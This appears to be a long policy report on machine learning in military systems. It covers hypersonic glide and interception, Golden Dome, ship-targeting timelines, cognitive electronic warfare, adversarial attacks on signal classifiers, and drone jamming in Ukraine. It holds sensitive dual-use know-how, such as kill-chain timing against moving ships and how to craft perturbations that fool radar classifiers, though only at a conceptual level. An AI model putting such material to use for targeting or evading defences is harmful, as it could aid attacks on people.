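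*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) tries to prevent learning software from steering a vehicle into flight conditions that have no safe continuation. The method works out which conditions have at least one safe continuation, then removes any action that leads out of them, including actions that look harmless at the time. The software learns only from the actions that remain. The safety guarantee holds only for a simplified model, which divides continuous flight into a finite number of boxes and treats the vehicle as a single point moving in a vertical plane. The model does not cover turning left or right, keeping the vehicle from tumbling or avoiding an interceptor.

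Rastgoftar summarises earlier studies that compare learned programs with conventional ones. Gaudet and colleagues trained a guidance program for gliders to cope with uncertain aerodynamics and faulty sensors. When conditions departed from the plan, it outperformed a standard controller that followed a precomputed best path. Another learned program assigned hypersonic weapons to targets almost as well as a conventional optimisation method, in a small fraction of the computing time.

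Conventional algorithms can also handle these limits. *Control Allocation Algorithm for Hypersonic Glide Vehicles with Input Limitations* (Autenrieb and Gruhn, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center, describes one that kept a simulated glider under control within similar constraints. The algorithm favours settings that produce less drag, which also tends to keep the surface cooler and make the glider harder for infrared sensors to detect.

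Route planning software uses a map of the defences to score each possible path on range lost in turning, time in view of radars and exposure to interceptors, then searches for the path with the best overall score. Conventional software can do this before launch. A planner trained by machine learning might do it during flight, for instance after a radar switches on in an unexpected place. But a detour still uses energy. Wright and Tracy calculated that a 30-degree turn at Mach 15 uses up 450 km of range, so a late change of route could put the target out of reach.

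### Predicting, tracking and sharing out interceptors

A defender firing at a distant glider has to aim at the place where the glider will be when the interceptor arrives. If the glider starts a turn of radius R at speed v, its distance from its original line after time t is roughly

d ≈ v²t² / 2R.

Using Wright and Tracy's figures of 4.5 km per second for speed and 4,000 km for turning radius, a turning glider is 9 km to either side of its original line after one minute and about 230 km after five. Because this distance grows with the square of time, even arriving slightly sooner helps an interceptor. Getting there in four minutes instead of five reduces the 230 km to about 145 km.

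To narrow down a glider's possible paths further, researchers can train a neural network on many simulated glides to estimate the likely path from the first part of a flight. Many physically possible turns are unlikely because a glider has to save energy and reach a worthwhile target. As with nuclear crises, there are few real examples to train on, so defenders have to guess at the shape and tactics of an opponent's glider. An attacker who knows this can add turns just to mislead them.

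An infrared satellite measures the direction of a hot object but not its distance, so a defender needs at least two views to locate it. With ten gliders in flight, two satellites each record ten dots, and there are 3,628,800 ways to pair them. Conventional algorithms find the best pairing without trying them all, but the task becomes much harder with more satellites and with missed or false detections. Machine learning can help by recognising how a particular object brightens and dims, or by discarding sunlit clouds that look like missiles.

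The defender then has to divide its interceptors among the incoming missiles. Better prediction of where the missiles will land can help more than better allocation. If each interceptor hits with probability p, and the shots are independent, a missile targeted by n interceptors has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through. Suppose a defender has 12 interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of hitting, against eight missiles. Firing two at each of four missiles and one at each of the others lets through 1.6 missiles on average. If software correctly predicts that two of the eight will land in the sea, the defender can fire two at each of the remaining six, and only about 0.5 get through on average.

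### A simulated interception

Gaudet's paper is the most detailed recent test of machine learning on the defending side. It simulates the last phase of an engagement in the upper atmosphere, with an interceptor flying at 2.3 to 2.6 km per second and an evading target at 3 to 4 km per second, or about Mach 10 to 13. The interceptor scores a hit if it passes within 25 cm of the target. Gaudet compared a standard autopilot with the same autopilot when a learned program adjusts its settings during flight, and with a fully learned controller that moves the fins directly. He ran 5,000 simulated engagements for each case.

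| Simulated conditions | Standard autopilot | With learned adjustment | Fully learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Evading target, small errors | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Target able to turn twice as hard | 52% | 53% | 83% |
| Target weaving once a second | 24% | 30% | 88% |
| Vertical weave absent from training, new starting positions | 42% | 47% | 70% |
| Ten times the nose-cone distortion | 11% | 15% | 27% |

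The learned controller has an advantage only when the target dodges and the interceptor's instruments give false readings. An interceptor's sensors view the target through a nose cone that bends the incoming signal slightly, by an amount that changes as the interceptor turns. Turning can therefore make the target seem to move when it hasn't, and when the interceptor reacts, it causes another false movement. Small distortions are manageable, but at ten times the original level, even the learned controller misses nearly three times out of four.

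Gaudet calculates that a defender would need 2.5 interceptors with the standard autopilot to match one with the 95 per cent hit rate. That would matter a great deal to a country as short of interceptors as Ukraine. But the calculation assumes that one interceptor's miss doesn't make another's more likely, and two interceptors that follow the same bad track or share a software fault will probably both miss.

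The simulation also makes the task easier by giving the interceptor the target's exact relative speed. Gaudet didn't make the controllers estimate that speed, so as to compare them fairly, and acknowledges that including the estimation significantly affects performance. The gap between 70 and 95 per cent is therefore decent evidence that the learned controller steers better, but not that a real interceptor would hit 95 per cent of its targets.

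Certification could slow adoption too. Engineers can check a standard autopilot with well-established stability tests, though Gaudet notes that these rely on simplified aerodynamics and that extensive simulation is needed anyway. The version with learned adjustments could pass the same tests if its designers limited how much the settings could change. That makes it easier to certify than the fully learned controller, but its improvement was smaller.

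### What the United States has built

Early-warning satellites do not track gliders precisely enough to guide an interceptor to them, so defenders need more satellites in lower orbits. The Pentagon launched two prototype satellites for this purpose in February 2024. In a test off Hawaii in March 2025, an American destroyer tracked a hypersonic target and simulated firing an interceptor at it.

Replacing the older early-warning satellites has been slow. Albon (2025), in *Space Force’s first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026*, reported that the first launch had been delayed, as congressional auditors had long predicted.

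The Glide Phase Interceptor would close the gap in existing defences by hitting weapons during the glide. The United States and Japan agreed in 2024 to develop it together, and the Missile Defense Agency chose Northrop Grumman as the American contractor that year. Plans in 2025 put delivery around 2035. Until then, defenders will mostly have to intercept gliders in their final descent.

Golden Dome is the programme meant to join these pieces together. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for a defence against missile attacks of every kind, including those from Russia and China. In September 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a narrower start, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2028, the Pentagon would connect existing systems to defend against attacks by "rogue"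 states and surprise attacks on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technologies such as directed-energy weapons and quantum devices.

The tests so far are much more modest than the plan. Twelve contractors working on space-based interceptors have passed ground tests of propulsion and of data transfer from sensors to interceptors, though not all of them had to demonstrate the same things. Flight tests start in 2027, when contractors will have to show that they can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space, which falls well short of hitting a missile.

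The first large tests of the wider Golden Dome system were mainly about software. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said they checked new links between sensors and weapons and were designed to be the biggest yet. Bigger and more complex tests are planned for the next year, if Congress funds them. Guetlein called the results so far very promising but gave few details. The focus on software makes sense if the hard part is passing a track from one system to another in time, which is also where machine learning would be most useful. However, a successful data link is only weak evidence that an interceptor would hit its target.

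Nobody outside the Pentagon can say with much confidence what Golden Dome will cost. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system carrying out the whole executive order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, or $60 billion a year. Guetlein's figure is $185 billion over ten years, or $18.5 billion a year. The two estimates are probably for different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on Golden Dome's design.

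Funding for Golden Dome is also uncertain. The administration wanted about $17 billion for 2027 through a special budget bill that Republicans could pass without Democratic votes. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reports that Republican-led appropriators sharply cut the request in a draft bill and warned that relying on special budget bills "threatens" the programme's success. According to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*, the White House has asked Congress to allow $5 billion more for the programme under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that normally holds spending at the previous year's level.

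### Hitting a moving ship

Coordinates are enough to aim a missile at a building, but an aircraft carrier moves, so the attacker needs a recent sighting and has to complete several steps before it goes out of date. A carrier travelling at 30 knots, for example, covers about 56 km in an hour, and the attacker may be 1,500 km away.

The attacker first has to find the carrier. If the last sighting was six hours ago, the carrier could be anywhere within 333 km of that position, an area of about 350,000 square km, or roughly the size of Germany. Satellites, aircraft, drones or radio receivers have to search that area, and analysts have to distinguish the carrier from tankers and decoys. The attacker then sends the position to a launcher, someone approves the shot, and the crew fires.

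At an average of 3 km per second, the missile travels 1,500 km in a little over eight minutes, during which the ship moves almost 8 km. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h would take 100 minutes, and the ship could move 93 km in that time. Close to the target, the missile has to find the ship with its own sensor and steer towards it while the ship's defences try to shoot the missile down.

All of this has to fit within a time limit. If the missile can find and reach a ship within a distance r of the expected position, and the ship moves at speed v, then

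age of the sighting + analysis + launch + flight ≤ r / v.

If r is 20 km, the limit is about 21 minutes. Flight takes eight of those minutes, and if approval and launch take five, eight are left for everything else. If analysts need 15 minutes to find the carrier in the images, the missile may arrive in the wrong place even if they received the images immediately. Software that finds the carrier in one minute makes the attack possible, but only if the images are less than about seven minutes old when the software receives them.

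AI speeds up analysis most, but the attacker is still limited by the need to track a fleet continuously. A satellite in low orbit circles Earth in about 90 minutes and usually passes over a different strip of ocean next time, and software cannot bring it back sooner. The attacker needs many satellites, an aircraft or drone that can stay near a well-defended fleet, or a way to send the missile updates on the fleet's position during its flight. AI can suggest where to look next, but the attacker must still have a sensor there.

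American officials think China is making progress on this. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, said in December 2026 that China was building AI and quantum computing into its targeting networks "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*). Rounds may well have seen classified evidence, but it isn't clear from his remark whether he meant faster analysis or better coverage of the ocean, which is the difference that matters to a ship's crew.

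The chain also gives the defender several chances to stop an attack, because every step must work and disrupting one may be enough. White recommends interfering with an opponent's ability to detect and locate American forces and pass their positions to launchers, since interceptors alone cannot cope with a large enough salvo.

### Chinese research on evading defences

In November 2026 the New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese military and civilian studies. Much of it concerns Chinese fears that American AI could find and destroy China's nuclear missiles. It also covers Chinese work on using AI to help missiles get past defences, though accounts of that work differ in an important way.

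According to Stanciuc's (2026) summary of the review in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, China is "testing" AI for this purpose. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, describes studies concerning the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles. These studies examine how AI could help hypersonic and ballistic missiles evade an opponent's defences. "Testing" could mean anything from a simulation to a flight, and the studies may be no more than papers.

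The more cautious reading is probably safer, because a published study is good evidence that researchers take an idea seriously but weak evidence that a missile carries the software. Researchers may also publish work that isn't close to use, for example to win funding or impress foreign readers. But the most advanced work could be secret, so the published studies don't show the limit of what China can do. Those studies do suggest that American planners shouldn't assume a Chinese glider will fly like the ones in their training data.

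### Whether attack or defence gains more

Machine learning seems to help defence more than offence in attacks on fixed targets. Missiles could already hit buildings and runways without it, so better steering adds little. The defender has the harder calculation, and Gaudet's results suggest that learning helps most when the target is dodging. The defence could still fail, because an attacker can respond by firing more missiles until the battery runs out of interceptors.

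In attacks on moving targets, machine learning probably helps the attacker more than the defender. Finding the target used to take long enough that it could move away, and machine learning shortens that delay. White's case for destroying launchers before they fire also depends on finding targets quickly. The attacker also chooses when to strike and can wait until the sensors are in place, while the defender has to be ready all the time.

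Better defences can also weaken strategic stability. In the earlier example, a successful first strike cuts a country's force from 1,000 missiles to 50. Suppose its rival has 100 interceptors and fires two at each missile, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting. Against the full force, the rival can engage only 50 missiles and stops about 45, so some 955 get through. Against the 50 survivors, it also stops about 45, but only four or five get through. If the hit rate rises to 95 per cent, the expected number of survivors getting through falls to about 0.1. The defence therefore helps a country that strikes first far more than one that is struck first, so in the simple model it lowers F much more than S.

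Those numbers are far too favourable to the defender. Intercontinental warheads travel mostly through space, where Gaudet's fin-steered interceptor could not follow them, and an attacker can surround them with decoys. But Russian and Chinese planners have to decide now how many missiles they will need in the 2030s, before anyone knows how well Golden Dome works. They have a strong reason to assume it will work better than the tests so far suggest, and to build more missiles in response.

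## How is machine learning changing electronic warfare?

Missiles, interceptors and the networks that guide them depend on radar and radio signals, which an opponent can jam or fake. Machine learning can help a jammer recognise an unfamiliar signal and work out a response. It can also help a weapon finish its attack after jamming cuts it off from its operator or navigation satellites. Most published research concerns signal recognition, but self-guidance has spread faster in practice, mainly because of the war in Ukraine.

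### Signal libraries and their limits

Armed forces have traditionally prepared to jam radars by building a library of their signals. Ships, aircraft and satellites record an opponent's radars in peacetime, and analysts note each radar's frequency, pulse length and the gaps between pulses. Engineers then work out how to jam each one and load the responses onto aircraft. In combat, an aircraft's receiver measures an incoming pulse, finds the closest match in the library and triggers the prepared response.

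This is fast and predictable as long as the enemy's radars behave as they did in peacetime. But modern radars set their signals in software and can change them easily, and armed forces hold some signals back for wartime. Popular Science's *BAE Systems Wants To Defeat Jammers With Thinking Machines* quotes an expert named Niedzwiecki on these "war reserve" modes, which an opponent may never have recorded. RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* concludes that the existing American process for updating libraries is too slow for such threats. Karen Haigh, who co-wrote a textbook on the subject, warns in Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology* that a new emitter can be lethal in less than a minute.

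Cognitive electronic warfare does this work during an engagement rather than in the laboratory. In *Cognitive Electronic Warfare*, Haigh (2026) requires such a system to understand and predict the signals around it, make decisions in pursuit of a goal and learn from its own actions, quickly enough to matter to the mission and with minimal human supervision. A receiver that uses a neural network only to recognise signals would not qualify as cognitive.

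DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, took up the idea around 2010. Its BLADE programme aimed to jam unfamiliar radio communications, and its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) programme aimed to jam unfamiliar radars. In both, software would devise the countermeasure during the mission.

### How the loop works

A cognitive system starts with a receiver that turns radio waves into a stream of number pairs, called I/Q samples, which record the wave's strength and phase at each instant. Covering 100 MHz of spectrum takes at least 100 million pairs per second, so the computer has to be close to the antenna.

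Next, the software separates signals that arrive mixed together. Suppose one radar sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds and another every 700. The software can try different intervals, pull out the pulses that fit one of them, and repeat the search on the rest. If a radar varies its intervals at random, this method fails, and the software has to use other clues such as direction and frequency.

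The software then classifies each signal. It often starts by identifying the modulation, the way the transmitter varies the wave to carry information or sharpen a radar's measurements. It may also try to infer what a radar is doing. For example, a radar that starts sending pulses much more frequently may have switched from searching the sky to tracking one aircraft.

Machine learning helps a system choose a response only when its opponent is predictable. If a radar picks one of ten frequencies at random for each burst, a jammer that can cover only one frequency will match it 10 per cent of the time, however much it learns. If the radar uses one of the ten 40 per cent of the time, a jammer that learns this pattern can match it 40 per cent of the time. A well-designed radar can deliberately avoid such patterns.

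Judging whether the response worked is the hardest step, because the jammer cannot see the enemy's screen. It has to infer the effect from the radar's behaviour. Suppose a radar changes frequency 80 per cent of the time when jamming works and 40 per cent of the time when it does not, because it changes frequency routinely anyway. If the technique has an even chance of working to begin with, seeing a change raises that chance only to

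0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67 per cent.

Three changes in three independent trials would raise it to 89 per cent, but the trials take time and reveal the technique to the enemy. The enemy can also mislead the system by reacting to jamming that failed, or by not reacting to jamming that worked.

A radar that stops transmitting is also hard to interpret, because it may be unable to detect targets, or its crew may be hiding it or relying on another radar's data. According to *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), a study by the British defence institute RUSI, Russian crews quickly learned to switch off their radars when Ukraine fired missiles that home in on radar signals.

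RF Essentials' *Cognitive Electronic Warfare*, a glossary from a commercial website, gives a time of under a millisecond for the loop of recognising a signal, choosing a response and judging the result. That is plausible for the first two steps, but not for the third. If the radar is 150 km away, the jamming takes half a millisecond to reach it, and any change in the radar's pulses takes another half a millisecond to come back, even if the radar reacts instantly.

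A radar resisting jamming has an easier version of this problem because it can check whether the target has reappeared in its own data. *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments* (2025) describes a design that recognises three types of jamming, then selects a radar waveform to suppress them. Machine learning may therefore help radars more than jammers. However, *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) criticises some earlier anti-jamming studies for assuming unrealistic advance knowledge of how the jammer will behave.

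### How well machines recognise signals

Researchers measure recognition at different signal-to-noise ratios, expressed in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(signal power / noise power).

At 0 dB the signal and the noise are equally strong. At −10 dB the signal has a tenth of the power of the noise, and at +20 dB it has 100 times as much.

O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, were among the first to train a neural network directly on I/Q samples (the digitized radio signal). Earlier programs used statistics chosen by experts. The team simulated 11 types of modulation, with distortions such as fading and clock drift, and gave the network recordings of just 128 samples. When signals were weak, the best network outperformed programs using the expert-chosen statistics by 2.5 to 5 dB, so it did as well with a signal 1.8 to 3.2 times weaker. Because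 signal power in open space falls with the square of distance, a receiver with this advantage could monitor an area about 1.8 to 3.2 times as large. The two approaches performed similarly at signal-to-noise ratios above +5 dB.

O'Shea and colleagues reported 87.4 per cent accuracy overall, but such an average depends heavily on how many weak signals the test contains, so scores at stated noise levels are more informative. The model in *A Lightweight Deep Learning Model for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) averaged 61 to 64 per cent on three standard datasets but reached 91 to 98 per cent at the most favourable noise levels. Tokluoglu and Keresteci (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification Using GRU Networks*, tested a network that processes a signal as a sequence, while *G-AMC* (2026) presents a method that needs very little computing power. *AIMC-Spec*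 (2026) is a benchmark for radar pulses, which are closer to the military problem than ordinary communications.

| Work | Signals | Weakest signal shown | Equal signal and noise | Strongest signal shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokluoglu and Keresteci | Digital communications | 55.3% at −10 dB | – | 98.5% at +15 dB |
| *G-AMC* | Communications | 8.7% at −10 dB | 44.7% | 83.3% at +20 dB |
| *AIMC-Spec*, best of five networks | Radar pulses | 57.4% at −6 dB | 71.5% | 74.3% at +6 dB |

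The results in these rows can't be ranked against each other, because the tests use different signals and probably differ in difficulty. All three methods perform much worse as noise increases. The best radar network still misidentifies about a quarter of pulses at +6 dB, when the signal is four times as strong as the noise. It does better on an easier task limited to frequency-modulated pulses, scoring 81 per cent at −6 dB and 91 per cent at +6 dB.

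Recent gains have been modest. *Cross-Validated Cross-Channel Self-Attention and Denoising for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2026) reports improvements of 3, 2.3 and 14 per cent over three older models between −8 and +2 dB. *Deep Meets Classical* (2026) found that hand-chosen statistics can still outperform a compact network when the signal is strong, so its method combines the two.

How much the noise matters in combat depends on the opponent. A radar's pulses are much stronger when they reach an aircraft than when their echoes return to the radar. RUSI's rule of thumb is that a listener can detect a radar from 50 per cent further away than the radar can detect objects. Some radars reduce this advantage by spreading their energy over time and frequency, which leaves the listener with a signal closer to the weak end of the table.

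Tests like these generally use signal types the network was trained on, but cognitive electronic warfare is supposed to handle new ones. A standard classifier has to choose from a fixed list. If it was trained on 24 modulations and receives a twenty-fifth, it will mislabel the signal as one of the 24, possibly with high confidence.

Designers can let the software label a signal "unknown", but because new signals are rare, many of these alerts will be false. Suppose ten signals in 1,000 are new, and the software catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the familiar ones. It produces about 59 alerts, and only nine are correct. Even a correct alert shows only that the signal is not in the library, and the system still has to find a response.

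### Fooling a signal classifier

An opponent can also design a signal to cause errors. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) sets out the usual formulation. Given a signal x with true type y, the attacker looks for a small disturbance δ that does the following:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), while keeping the size of δ below a limit.

Here f is the classifier and L measures how wrong its answer is. A tiny disturbance can be enough to change that answer. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 256 numbers in a 128-sample recording by +1 or −1, adds up the results and labels the signal "friendly" if the total is above zero. If the total is 2 and an attacker shifts every number by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total, it falls by 2.56 and the label changes. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.16. Neural networks are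 more complicated, but small coordinated changes can add up in much the same way.

*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) applies this idea to radars that use neural networks to recognise jamming. A successful disturbance could make the network produce a wrong result with high confidence, so that the radar misidentifies its target or loses track of it. This is harder in combat than on a computer. The attacker usually cannot inspect the opponent's network, so they have to design the disturbance against a substitute and hope it also works on the real one. The disturbance also has to survive the radar's signal processing, which may filter out small irregularities.

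The best-known defence is to include disturbed signals in the training data. This helps against attacks that resemble the training examples, but it usually makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary signals and does not guarantee protection against new attacks. A simpler precaution is to avoid relying on a single classifier. If a system compares a neural network with hand-chosen statistics, or radar with an infrared camera, the attacker has to fool both in the same way. Attackers can also still use older tricks, such as putting a real transmitter of the right type on a decoy, and training on disturbed signals does not help against this.

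### What armed forces have in service

There is little public evidence of a complete cognitive loop in service. US Army brigades have electronic warfare equipment with machine-learning software that matches signals to known libraries and gives each match a confidence level. This speeds up the library method without replacing it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* describes full cognitive systems largely in the future tense, and RAND treats in-flight reprogramming as a capability the United States still has to create. In JED's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of EW* (2026), Haigh blames institutional barriers for slow adoption.

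China is clearly interested in using machine learning for electronic warfare. *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Han and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes software trained to place radars so that jamming does the least harm. Two members of the team work at China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics. This link to industry makes eventual use more likely, but the paper does not establish that Chinese forces have such a system. Russia has repeatedly adapted its electronic warfare in Ukraine, but the best-documented changes are new antennas, frequencies and tactics, none of which requires a jammer that learns during an engagement.

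American and Chinese forces may well have secret systems more advanced than those used in Ukraine, but the public record of that war is still the best available guide to what works in combat.

### Satellite-guided weapons in Ukraine

Signals from navigation satellites reach the ground with roughly a ten-quadrillionth of a watt, so a modest jammer can drown them out. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by GPS, hit its targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 per cent after six weeks, as Russia adapted its jamming. Isegoria's blog post *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes the passage, which does not explain how anyone measured these figures.

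The GMLRS guided rocket also became less effective, but more slowly. RUSI, using data from Ukraine's armed forces, reports that its hit rate fell from close to 70 per cent in 2022 to around 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8 per cent in 2025. RUSI attributes the decline mainly to Russian air defences, which learned to track and shoot down the rockets. Jamming also contributed. Isegoria lists GMLRS with Excalibur among the GPS-guided weapons that jamming made much less accurate. The hit rates do not show how much of the decline each cause explains. RUSI also notes that Ukraine can raise the hit rate again by combining the right weapons with good intelligence and its own electronic warfare.

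Russia has gone in the opposite direction with glide bombs, which are ordinary bombs fitted with wings and satellite guidance. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua used satellite images to count 704 craters near Selydove in June 2025, 285 of them outside open fields. Random bombing would have put about 218 there, so the actual number was 1.3 times as high. Near Huliaipole between May and July 2026, the ratio was between almost 2 and 3.5, which suggests that far more bombs were landing near worthwhile targets.

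The comparison is rough because the analysts do not know what Russia was aiming at and the two landscapes must differ. Even if every bomb near Selydove had landed outside the fields, the ratio there could not have exceeded 704/218, or 3.2. Still, an increase from 1.3 to nearly 2 or more is large enough to take seriously.

The analysts attribute it to better antennas. Russia's Kometa antenna has several elements, each of which receives the jamming at a slightly different moment. The receiver can cancel whatever arrives from the jammer's direction by combining the elements' signals in the right proportions. In principle, an antenna with n elements can cancel up to n − 1 jammers in different directions. Russia moved from four elements to eight by March 2024 and to 12 by April 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence reports that a 16-element version is in mass production. Ukraine might need at least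 16 well-placed jammers to overwhelm that version, whereas four were once enough. The technique works without machine learning, and the mathematics behind it is decades old.

### Drones that no longer need a signal

Most small attack drones in Ukraine began as first-person-view drones, or FPVs, which a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. The radio link is weakest near the target, where the drone is far from its pilot and can be close to a jammer. Received power falls with the square of distance, so a drone 10 km from its pilot and 100 m from an equally powerful jammer receives about 10,000 times as much power from the jammer as from the pilot.

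Machine vision can steer a drone through the last part of its flight, even if it loses its link to the pilot. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the screen. Software stores that part of the image, finds the closest match in each new frame, and steers the drone towards it. At 100 km/h, a drone that loses its link 300 m from the target needs to guide itself for only about 11 seconds. This is much easier than searching a battlefield alone, though smoke, poor light or a decoy can still make it fail.

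Automated guidance for the last part of a drone's flight has spread widely. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) reports that Russia's Lancet, an attack drone used heavily against Ukrainian artillery, had it by the end of 2023. Trench Art, a military newsletter, judges that similar software has largely solved the jamming problem that once threatened Ukraine's drone campaign. People still do most of the flying. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a Norwegian report, describes drones that pilots fly by hand until a neural network takes over for the last stretch.

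Few measured results are available. Developers advertise up to fourfold improvements in hit rates, but they have a commercial interest in these claims. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, cites 130 drone strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. The drones have a range of 30 to 200 km and use AI to home in on their targets semi-autonomously. The strikes show that the drones work, but the success rate is unknown without the number launched.

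Fibre-optic drones solve the problem differently, by unspooling a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam or trace. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that they now make up 70 per cent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The National Guard may be unusual among Ukrainian forces, because the Kyiv Independent describes Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia.

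Price may limit the use of fibre-optic drones more than any countermeasure does. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50 km spool of fibre has risen from about $300 to $2,500, while a complete radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. Russia and Ukraine both import most of their cable from China, often from the same suppliers.

Electronic warfare in Ukraine is also partly a contest of ordinary firepower, because jammers give away their position when they transmit and have become targets. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe how Russia's Rubicon unit hunts Ukrainian electronic warfare equipment, radars and drone crews, using electronic reconnaissance to find powerful drone antennas. Pushing the jammers back from the front makes it easier for Russian drones to attack those crews.

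### When jamming works but the drone keeps coming

Drones that guide themselves without an outside signal still get through the jamming over Kyiv. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said in December 2026 that one jamming network over the capital stops Russia's long-range Shahed drones from using GPS and another stops Russian operators from steering them by radio. The drones that get through strike practically "at random", according to a quotation in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. Beskrestnov explained that jamming forces the drones to select targets with their on-board systems, The New Voice of Ukraine reports in *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026).

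Beskrestnov has a reason to present the jamming as a success, and outsiders cannot easily check how each drone found its target. If the account is right, jamming protects particular buildings better than it protects a city, because a drone that misses a power station may hit an apartment block instead. Attacks on 2 December killed at least nine people and damaged the German embassy. Whether or not a self-guided drone hit the embassy, jamming makes weapons more likely to hit places nobody chose, including some that could draw in another country.

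Overall hit rates do not isolate the effect of jamming, because guns, missiles and interceptor drones also lower them. According to CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October*, 15 to 20 per cent of Shaheds hit their targets in 2025. RUSI reports that less than 10 per cent of the munitions in Ukraine's long-range strikes reach a target in Russia. Russia has fitted some Shaheds with jammers to counter the interceptor drones, with mixed early results according to a US analyst cited in Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*.

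### How long an advantage lasts

Patt also told Congress that a new weapon is at its most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. A rough calculation on the Excalibur figures gives a similar result. If the hit rate fell by a constant proportion each day, its half-life was

42 days × ln 2 / ln(70/6) ≈ 12 days.

The same calculation for GMLRS, from 70 to 8 per cent over about three years, gives a half-life of roughly a year, which suggests that two weeks is too short as a general rule. Jamming a frequency that an existing jammer covers may take little more than a change of settings, while learning to shoot down rockets takes new tactics, training and better coordination between radars and launchers.

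Other cases fit this pattern fairly well. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans recount that Russian drones on a new frequency caught Ukrainian forces near Pokrovsk unprepared, and several villages fell before they adapted. That kind of surprise is probably short-lived. The improvement in glide-bomb accuracy became noticeable in late 2025 and early 2026, and Militarnyi reports only a slight decline between May and July, which the analysts think may reflect Ukrainian adaptation. Fibre-optic control has no obvious electronic countermeasure.

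Machine learning could shorten the time needed for software-based adaptation, perhaps from weeks to minutes. It can't turn a four-element antenna into a 16-element one or make a jammer transmit on a band its hardware doesn't support. It also can't jam a drone that receives no signals, and quantum sensors might eventually let more weapons navigate without satellites. The side that produces and installs new equipment faster may therefore gain more than the side with the better classifier.

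Even an advantage that lasts two weeks could matter a great deal in a war between nuclear powers. Ukraine and Russia have had years to learn from each other's signals, but the most dangerous part of a war between the United States and China might last only days. Each side would face the other's war reserve modes, which are kept secret until wartime, for the first time. If its library of known signals was wrong at the start, it might not be corrected soon enough to help. This is the strongest military argument for cognitive systems, which would have a chance of adapting in time.

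It also creates a reason to attack first. A jamming technique works best before the enemy has seen it, so a government that has one will want to save it for the opening of a war. It may also fear that the enemy will discover the technique before then. Suppose, in the simple model of striking first, that the technique would blind enough radars to lower F from 90 to 70 while S stays at 100. The threshold for attack then falls from 0.9 to 0.7, but only while the technique remains secret.

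Nobody can test a machine-learning system for electronic warfare on signals the enemy has never transmitted, so its performance against those signals is uncertain. That uncertainty ought to discourage a cautious leader from attacking, provided that the people who built the system admit it.

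## What can quantum computing and AI do for each other in military use?

So far, AI has helped quantum technology more than the reverse. Machine learning helps correct errors in quantum computers and remove noise from quantum sensors, which could guide aircraft when satellite navigation is jammed. No quantum computer has yet beaten the best ordinary AI at a practical task. Breaking encryption, the best-known military use of quantum computers, would require a far larger machine than anyone is known to have built. AI models running on ordinary computers have already found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use.

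### Errors in quantum computers

Heat, stray fields and imperfect control signals disturb qubits. *Entangled Frontiers*, a primer by Wenting He (2026) for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reports that operations on two qubits go wrong about 0.1 to 1 per cent of the time in the best superconducting machines. Even at 0.1 per cent, a calculation with 1,000 such operations has only a 37 per cent chance of finishing without error. The primer puts the rate needed for useful chemistry and materials science at around 0.0001 per cent, or one error in a million operations. Codebreaking takes billions of operations, so it needs a much lower rate still.

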